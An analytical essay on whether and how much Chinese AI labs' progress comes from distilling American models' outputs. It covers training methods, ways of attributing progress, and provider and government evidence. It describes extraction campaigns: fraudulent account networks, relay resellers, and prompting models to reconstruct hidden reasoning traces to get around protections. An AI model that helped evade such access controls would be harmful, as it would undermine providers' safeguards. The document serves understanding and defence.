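# How Much of a Follower AI Lab's Progress Comes from Distillation

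## What the dispute is about and how one model learns from another

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models, usually to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one. A company can also distill a competitor's model by paying for access, sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers.

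American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing that. The accused companies make some of the strongest models outside the United States, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi series and Alibaba's Qwen series. The dispute is about why these companies have kept closer to the American leaders (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) than one would expect from their supply of computing power.

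On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this was an inference, made without direct evidence of state direction.

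In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, an unnamed US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed that, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

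China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the charge at least twice. In July, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, a ministry spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, that Chinese companies had done years of basic research, and that many US companies had themselves distilled from Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases in the Chinese companies' favour, though quick copying would also produce a short interval. The day after the September advisory, the ministry called the new charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charges, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless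 allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The ministry calls the accusations baseless, but it does not state that no Chinese company trained on American outputs, either in the July statement or in Xinhua's account of the September one. The July statement is therefore a little less absolute than the Georgetown University centre that translated it suggests in describing it as a flat rejection of the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models. The ministry's counter-charge also needs some care. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on top of Chinese open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone may download. These developers are borrowing, but starting from published weights is different from training on a closed model's answers.

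Much of the public argument is about permission. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accepts distillation that makes smaller and more efficient models but objects to covert, large-scale distillation of proprietary technology, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes unauthorised access in its definition of the problem. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing ones. Permission matters for law and policy, but it does not affect what the student model learns. The same million answers improve it by the same amount whether they were bought through an honest or a fraudulent account. For measuring progress, the useful definition of distillation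 therefore ignores permission and covers any training of one model on another's outputs, including the use of a teacher model to clean data or grade answers.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights in two main stages.

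In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. At each position in the text, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much of the structure behind them. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very good at answering questions or following instructions.

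Post-training is supposed to fix that, and two of its methods matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects problems with high-quality solutions and trains the model to imitate them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that its SFT set contained 20 billion tokens.

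Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example solutions. The developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and sometimes using tools such as web search. Successful attempts earn a reward, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in them. A model can learn strategies this way that were not in any example.

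A model that has had good SFT solves more of the RLVR problems, so it has more successes to learn from, and a developer can include the model's best answers in the next model's pre-training data. Help at one stage therefore affects all later training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the finished model's ability came from that help.

### Where a teacher's outputs can enter

CNAS lists four routes into this pipeline. The most obvious is synthetic data, where the developer has the teacher write problems, solutions or whole scenarios and adds them to the pre-training or SFT text. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in a November 2024 paper, one of more than 300 Chinese documents found by Reuters. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train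 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the Chinese team can keep reusing a good answer after the American model has answered a difficult question once.

Reasoning traces are the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. A student model learns more from them than from the answer alone, because it can imitate every step. Many American developers hide the traces for that reason. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say that customers can get around this by asking the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. This reconstruction may not match the hidden working, but a student model can still train on it.

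A developer can also use the teacher to check text it already owns for duplicates, junk and subtle errors, such as a mistake in a proof. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which a lab has a strong model process many tokens to get a few good tokens of training text.

The last route is to have a stronger model grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Some answers are easy to grade, since checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes no intelligence. But when a developer trains a model to convert an entire codebase into another programming language, the grader has to tell whether every interconnected feature survived, and a stronger model can do that. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers in this way.

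A student trained on synthetic answers and reasoning traces learns from text the teacher wrote. Cleaning and grading pass on only the teacher's judgements, so a student could benefit a lot from a teacher without training on any sentence the teacher wrote. In RLVR the student still has to produce its own attempts, so Lambert expects distillation to get harder as that method becomes more important.

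### The original technique

The word "distillation" comes from a narrower method. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to serve many users. The small network, called the student, learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For example, an image classifier given a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Those probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that the label "BMW" alone does not.

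A confident teacher's wrong answers have probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a "temperature" $T$ to the formula that turns the network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally $T$ is 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −2. At $T = 1$, the garbage truck gets about 0.09% and the carrot about 0.0006%. At $T = 5$, the three get roughly 75%, 18% and 7%, so the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the high temperature to match these softened targets and is then used at $T = 1$.

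On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, the bias for that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

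Hinton and colleagues measured the teacher's contribution by training the same small network with and without the teacher. The network made 72 fewer errors with the teacher. Nobody outside the Chinese labs has a comparable pair of training runs for a commercial Chinese model.

The original technique also needs access that customers do not normally get. For a language model the full set of probabilities covers every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, at every position in the text. A commercial interface returns the text alone, meaning one token drawn from each of those distributions. Some interfaces have added the probabilities of a handful of the likeliest tokens, which is still a long way from the whole. If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the two kinds of training minimise different quantities at each position:

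$$-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v) \quad \text{(full probabilities)} \qquad\qquad -\log q(y) \quad \text{(text only)}$$

The sum on the left runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, while $y$ on the right is the single token that the teacher sampled. Averaging the right-hand quantity over many draws from the teacher gives the left-hand quantity. A student can therefore learn the same thing from plain text, but the signal is noisier, so it needs more examples. This is one reason the two sides care so much about how many exchanges took place. Lambert prefers to call the current practice "synthetic data", but "distillation" is still the usual term.

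### Other ways to catch up

A follower can narrow the gap without a teacher. Its engineers may find algorithms that use computing power more efficiently. They have had reason to look, because in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. They may also read the leaders' published papers or hire the leaders' former employees. Leaders and followers train on much the same public data, which pushes their models towards the same abilities. The public internet now also contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and its competitors, which gets into pre-training even when no one intends to copy. The follower may also have more computing power than outsiders know about, from smuggled chips or machines rented abroad.

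After the advisory, analysts who spoke to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* pointed to efficiency as an explanation besides distillation. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) sorts the possible sources of Chinese progress by origin. It counts domestic chips, talent and data as homegrown, and smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff as US-derived. Showing that most Chinese progress is US-derived would therefore not show that distillation accounts for most of it.

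### Taken, used, decisive

People in this dispute often conflate three separate claims. One is that a company took outputs from an American model. The provider's records of which accounts sent which requests are direct evidence on this claim.

Another claim is that the company used those outputs to train a particular model. It may not have, since the people behind the accounts could have been comparing products or building a data set that then did badly in internal trials. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a given teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

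The claim that the outputs were decisive, or that they account for a stated share of the progress, depends on what the company would have achieved without them. Neither a record of requests nor a narrowing gap in test scores can show that by itself. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that regards distillation as a serious threat, writes that "Convergence does not establish causation" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

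Compared against these three claims, the opposing positions are closer than they sound. When the agencies call distillation the core of a strategy, they are describing what the companies do, and a company can build its strategy around something that contributes little. The official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap was making the claim that it is decisive. The two people who disagreed disputed only how much it contributes and did not deny that Chinese companies take and use American outputs. Even "one factor" among five could be the largest.

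CNAS tries to infer how much distillation matters from the fact that follower labs use it. These are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and their investment in distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it weren't helping them. That is a fair reason to think they gain something from it, but a poor guide to how much, because queries cost little compared with a data centre full of chips, and a firm would sensibly buy them for a modest gain.

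### Why the answer matters

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China to hold back Chinese AI. If Chinese labs kept up through better algorithms of their own, the controls may have limited their access to chips but still failed to hold back Chinese AI. If they kept up through distillation, they got around the controls by drawing on American models, and the remedy has more to do with who can query those models. If they used hidden computing power, that would point to weak enforcement. An article in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. A day after Washington announced more chip controls, Reuters reported that distillation could undercut such controls.

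People who agree on the cause could still disagree about the remedy. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a lab short of chips can buy answers it would otherwise have to generate itself. But he thinks that fully blocking distillation is close to impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the answer affects whether American companies can slow down for safety without losing their lead. A follower that depends on its teacher's outputs will tend to slow when the teacher does, but one that relies on its own research will use the time to catch up.

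## What it means to say how much came from distillation

All of these arguments depend on how far behind a follower would be if it had never trained on the teacher's outputs. If $L$ is the follower's lag behind the leading lab in months, the counterfactual contribution of distillation is

$$\text{contribution} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

If a lab trails the frontier by 8 months but would trail by 13 without distillation, it has gained 5 months from distillation. The gain can also be measured in other units, such as computing power. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

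Outsiders can estimate $L_{\text{with}}$ from public test scores, but they can't observe $L_{\text{without}}$ because it describes a lab that never existed. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask how many deaths a habit causes. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) defines an effect as a comparison between what would follow two different actions by the same person or population. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" therefore has no meaning without a stated alternative. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

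Comparing a lab that distills with one that doesn't won't reliably supply the missing number, because the two differ in other ways. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs for his newsletter Interconnected, thinks that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they are short of good data. Labs inside Alibaba or ByteDance can use data from the parent company's other businesses, so an independent lab could gain a lot from distillation and still trail one of them. It also isn't clear which labs belong in the comparison group, because Xu wrote in June 2026 and by September the American agencies had accused Alibaba of distilling too.

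### Several readings of "without distillation"

How much of a lab's progress came from distillation can depend heavily on whether we imagine it losing the outputs of one teacher, of every American model, or of every model built by anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower trails by 8 months when it can use both Claude and GPT, by 8.5 when it can use only one of them, and by 13 when it can use neither. Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully report that, acting alone, it would set the lab back only half a month by blocking it, even though the two companies together would set it back 5 months.

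The effect of removing all American outputs is also hard to determine because some reach labs indirectly, through other models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines started the supervised fine-tuning of its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, then Inkling learned from Claude indirectly. Anyone imagining a world without American outputs therefore has to decide whether K2.5 would exist in its present form.

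One also has to specify what the lab would otherwise do with the money and staff it uses for distillation. A lab that distills pays for queries, and its engineers spend time choosing questions and filtering answers. Distillation looks more valuable if those resources would sit idle than if the lab would spend them on the next best source of data. Suppose the follower trails by 8 months with distillation. Without it, the follower would trail by 13 months if the resources sat idle, but by 10 if it hired experts to write solutions. Distillation then contributes 2 months instead of 5 if the comparison is with hiring experts. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes a similar complication in medicine. Changing people's diets also changes their blood pressure, so an estimate that holds blood pressure fixed gets the effect of diet wrong.

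It also matters when distillation is removed. Ferguson and colleagues note that epidemiologists who calculate the effect of "eliminating" a risk factor are usually describing a population in which it was always absent. A lab that loses its teacher tomorrow differs from one that never had a teacher, because it keeps the data it has collected and the models it has trained on that data. Past distillation could therefore explain a lot of a lab's progress even if a ban today would barely slow the lab down.

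Finally, the result can depend on how a cause is removed. Greenland imagines a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If he had never smoked, he would have avoided the cancer and much of his risk of heart disease. If a new chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards. Both cases fit the description "without lung cancer", but he lives much longer in the first. Similarly, American companies could end distillation by keeping their best models private, which would also stop Chinese engineers from using those models in their daily work, or they could ban more accounts, which would stop only some distillation.

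Greenland concludes that policymakers should estimate the effects of actions they can take. For an official considering tighter access rules, a useful estimate accounts for evasion and for whatever the lab would do instead. A historian asking where a lab's ability came from has more reason to imagine that lab without ever having had the outputs.

### When two causes need each other

Even after choosing a reading, one cannot always divide the progress neatly among its causes. Consider another invented follower, which may or may not distill and may or may not have strong RLVR engineering:

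| What the follower has | Lag behind the leader |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 16 months |
| Distillation alone | 14 months |
| Strong RLVR engineering alone | 13 months |
| Both | 8 months |

Distillation and strong RLVR engineering together gain the lab 8 months. Distillation gains it 2 months if added first, from 16 to 14, and 5 if the lab already has strong RLVR engineering, from 13 to 8. RLVR engineering gains it 3 months if added first and 6 if added second. Each gains the lab more when combined with the other because RLVR works better on a model that has already imitated good reasoning. Separately they would gain 2 and 3 months, so the remaining 3 of the 8 months come from the combination.

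Suppose one commentator removes distillation from the finished lab, finds that 5 of the 8 months disappear, and calls distillation the main reason for the lab's progress. Another removes the RLVR engineering instead, finds that 6 of the 8 months disappear, and calls that the main reason. Both calculations are correct, even though the two claims add up to 11 months out of 8.

Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, wrote in June 2026 that distillation is far from the main driver and that the real leaps come from RLVR. Both claims could be true, as they are in the example, where the lab loses most of its gain without distillation but RLVR engineering is still worth more. Evidence that a lab needed distillation therefore doesn't by itself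 show what share of its progress came from distillation.

Attributed shares also add up to more than 100% in real public health data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths worldwide attributable to each of five risk factors. Smoking accounts for 39.1%, alcohol for 31.8%, a diet low in fruit for 19.0%, high body weight for 18.6% and chewing tobacco for 7.3%. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause. If a cancer needed both smoking and drinking, avoiding either would have prevented it, so the death counts towards both.

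### The Shapley average

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain so that the shares add up to the total. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as what that player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. To calculate it, one puts the factors in every possible order, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. With only distillation ($D$) and RLVR engineering ($R$) there are two orders. If $v$ is the number of months gained, the share of distillation is

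$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(D) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(D,R) - v(R)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the lab has neither factor. In the example, distillation's share is half of 2 plus half of 5, or 3.5 months. RLVR engineering's share is half of 3 plus half of 6, or 4.5 months, and the two shares add up to 8 months. Each factor's share is the months it would add alone plus half of the 3 extra months that come from combining them.

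*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) has already used this average to divide improvements in pre-training between larger scale and better algorithms, because the two also interact in its statistical model.

There is a good case for the method. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other rule has in combination. The shares add up to the total, they don't depend on the order in which factors are removed, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if outcomes are scaled or added together, the shares are too. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows what can go wrong without the method. Two donors support a project that needs both gifts and does 15 units of good. Each can claim all 15, making 30 in total, while the Shapley average gives them 7.5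 each. If they instead funded two separate projects worth 10 each, they would do 20 units of good. But a donor who wanted to maximise his own counterfactual impact would prefer the joint project, because he could claim 15 for it rather than 10.

That argument is about sharing credit fairly, and it doesn't show that removing distillation would set the lab back 3.5 months. Removing it would set the lab back 5 months if the lab has strong RLVR engineering and 2 months if it doesn't. The 3.5 is an average that gives both orders equal weight. One could argue that the weights shouldn't be equal, since a lab normally trains on a teacher's answers before it starts RLVR. Counting only that order gives distillation 2 months and RLVR engineering 6. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) develops a version of the method that uses causal knowledge in this way.

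The result also depends on how the analyst divides the factors. Suppose strong RLVR engineering requires both good practice problems and fast training software, and each is useless without the other. If the analyst lists these separately, there are three factors and six possible orders. Distillation adds 5 months in the two orders where it comes last and 2 months in each of the other four. Its average drops from 3.5 months to 3, although nothing about the lab has changed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a related problem in explaining individual model predictions, where several methods apply Shapley's idea to the same question and get different answers. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems in that field introduces further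 complications, such as the need for causal reasoning.

Reporting the joint effect separately is more informative. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to both together and 34.7% to neither. From these figures, a reader can calculate that ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, the sum of its own share and the joint share. For the invented lab, the equivalent report is 2 months from distillation alone, 3 from RLVR engineering alone and 3 from the combination. Either method needs all four lags in the table, and outsiders can observe only one of them for a real lab. A pair of training runs, identical except for the teacher's outputs, would provide a second.

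### What a lab would use instead

The most obvious substitute is another model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), writes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected model often taught better. He also thinks the best open models are now good enough that labs no longer need Claude or GPT. Anyone can download an open model, and no provider can close the account. But the lab then has to run the teacher on its own chips, which removes one of the main attractions of distillation for a company short of computing power.

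Human experts are another possible source of training data. Millidge points out that Western labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning. In his view, these labs are distilling from people, and Chinese labs could do the same, since China has plenty of experts. He suspects that Chinese labs train on models' answers instead because doing so is much cheaper and easier and gives much of the same quality. If he is right, distillation mostly saves them money and time compared with the next best source.

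Xu's visits suggest that the switch would take time. He found no full-fledged industry in China supplying such data, and one lab told him it had tried Chinese vendors and found their work poor. He considers this a market problem rather than a technical one, because the business is easy to enter and would grow if labs demanded it. He expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs. If he is right, distillation would contribute more over six months than over three years.

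A lab could also do without a teacher by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training it on the correct answers. Millidge notes that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model using only RLVR on a pre-trained base, though this was less efficient than starting from example reasoning. Extra computing power would help a lab train this way. Millidge argues from how training works rather than from a measured comparison, and his own company distills from other models, but his case does show that a lab can make progress without a teacher.

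Substitutes for a frontier model's answers are scarcest in areas where only the leading labs are strong. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower entering that field could use a frontier model's answers to get started.

### Lasting gains and the ability to overtake

A follower that gains 5 months from distillation may keep them without further distilling, or it may have to keep distilling to avoid falling back. Suppose two followers both trail the leader by 8 months. One used a teacher to learn how to write long chains of reasoning, and now makes its own training data. If it loses the teacher, it still trails by 8 months a year later. The other makes 9 months' worth of the leader's progress each year through its own work and gets the remaining 3 from the teacher's newest outputs. If it loses the teacher, it trails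 by 11 months after one year and 14 after two. We therefore can't tell from a lab's current lag alone which kind of gain it has had.

Lambert's account suggests something in between, in which distillation gives a lab a useful boost whenever it enters a new field and the lab then does a lot of its own work. He expects the growth of reinforcement learning to make distillation matter less overall, but the boosts could continue for as long as American labs keep opening new fields.

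Epoch AI argues that a lab can make up for having less computing power in three ways. Copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs mainly help it catch up, while only developing better methods faster than the leaders gives it a chance of overtaking them. Xu's claim that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher is too strong, however. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

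A follower can also combine a teacher's outputs with its own reinforcement learning, and use the months it saves to develop methods the leader doesn't have. If it then overtook the leader, it would have done so through its own research, but it might not have managed this in time without distillation.

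## Account records, documents and testimony

It is easier to find out whether a company took outputs from an American model than what it did with them. Every request goes through servers run by the model's developer or a cloud company, which can record who sent it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described what they had seen, and the US government gave its own account in September.

### What the providers saw

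Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax nevertheless obtained over 16 million exchanges (each a request to the model and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, which is less than 1% of the total.

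To identify who was behind the fraudulent accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, network infrastructure and metadata (the technical information attached to each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the campaign against the company's public product plans. Anthropic has high confidence in all three identifications, but it has not published the metadata, so outsiders can't check the matches.

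Anthropic also had to infer that these customers were distilling Claude and not just using it. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably building a training set.

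DeepSeek's requests fit this explanation well. The company had Claude narrate its reasoning and grade answers. It also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Few ordinary customers would want such things in bulk. The subject matter is weaker evidence against Moonshot and MiniMax, whose accounts concentrated on coding and using software tools. Many programmers use Claude for the same work, so the case against these two companies depends more on the repetitive pattern of their requests.

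On 10 June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that the alleged extraction involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A programmer using a coding assistant could easily send that many, so a provider that examined accounts one at a time would see little unusual.

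OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Neither statement includes the number of exchanges. If OpenAI is right about what the code was for, the statement about it is more direct evidence of purpose than a pattern of requests would be.

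In the memo, which also covered DeepSeek's past models, OpenAI told the committee that the company was extracting results to train R1's successor, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. OpenAI and Microsoft had already claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank.

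Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently so that the senders could reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. The 100,000 figure therefore counts attempts, and the senders may have got little of what they wanted.

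Google attributed extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming a company or a country. Some later writers have described its account as more specific than it is. Mahmood (2026) cited it in written testimony to the House committee to support a statement that Google and other American companies had accused Chinese companies. CNAS correctly notes that Google identified no particular actors, but later in the same paper lists Google among the companies whose reports attribute campaigns to particular Chinese entities.

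Anthropic and OpenAI are not neutral, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Still, the two rivals separately traced traffic to DeepSeek employees, and other companies confirmed some of what Anthropic saw. It would be surprising if all of these identifications were wrong. The evidence that Chinese companies took outputs from American models is strong, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

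### What the counts miss and what they may include

Anthropic's two disclosures together cover roughly 45 million exchanges and 49,000 accounts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) calls the company figures lower bounds and points out that nobody has independently verified them.

The real total is probably higher. Anthropic can count only requests to Claude, and the same companies may also have used GPT, Gemini or Grok. It may also miss some requests to Claude, because customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service send their requests to Amazon, which promises not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS concludes that when a campaign is spread over several companies, each sees only part of it.

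Resellers make account records harder to interpret. Many Chinese users reach American models through services known as transfer stations, which pass on requests and hide where they came from. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and replace any that a provider bans. A provider that finds such a network still has to work out which of the reseller's customers wrote which requests. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP notes that using a relay does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

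Even requests that came from an accused company may have had nothing to do with training. In their September advisory, the American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for ordinary internal software work. A Chinese engineer who wants such help has to get around Anthropic's regional ban, so everyday use and distillation can both involve fraudulent accounts. Coding assistants also send many requests for a single task. Anthropic has not published the share of each company's exchanges that fits the pattern of a training set. The counts are therefore probably a minimum for these companies' use of American models, but not necessarily for the amount of training data they collected.

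### What the September advisory adds

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the providers did. The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and they link the outputs of particular American models to particular Chinese ones. They write that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for M2, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT for Step 4. According to the advisory and SecureWorld's summary of it, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

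The agencies make these claims about use without publishing the training files or internal messages that would let a reader check them, though they may have intelligence they cannot release. Some of their findings closely match Anthropic's, including DeepSeek's requests for reasoning and MiniMax's quick switch to a newly released Claude model, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But the lists of American models cover several providers and must rest on more than Anthropic's February post.

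The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Claude 3.7, which is on the list, came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the stated period had ended. DeepSeek can't have used any of these to train the original R1 or V3, though the agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that it released later in 2025.

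The original R1 started the dispute, but only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT-4 models on the advisory's list are old enough for DeepSeek to have trained R1 on their outputs. The list does not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 roughly matched in tests, although Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of extracting o1's hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek may still have used o1, but the advisory is poor evidence that it did.

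Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to train on its outputs.

### Chinese documents

Some of the best evidence that developers train on rival models' outputs comes from Chinese researchers themselves. The Reuters review carried by AsiaOne covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model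 to organise such work.

The researchers in these cases recorded the teacher model, the student model and the purpose, so there is no need to guess who sent the requests or why. The review also found companies developing software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the material, so the practice has spread beyond university experiments.

The papers mostly concern smaller models. They show that people at Alibaba have trained models on GPT outputs, but not that the company trained its most capable Qwen model that way. A company is also less likely to publish the training method for its best product than for a research project. The government documents in the review encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not instruct anyone to distill American models.

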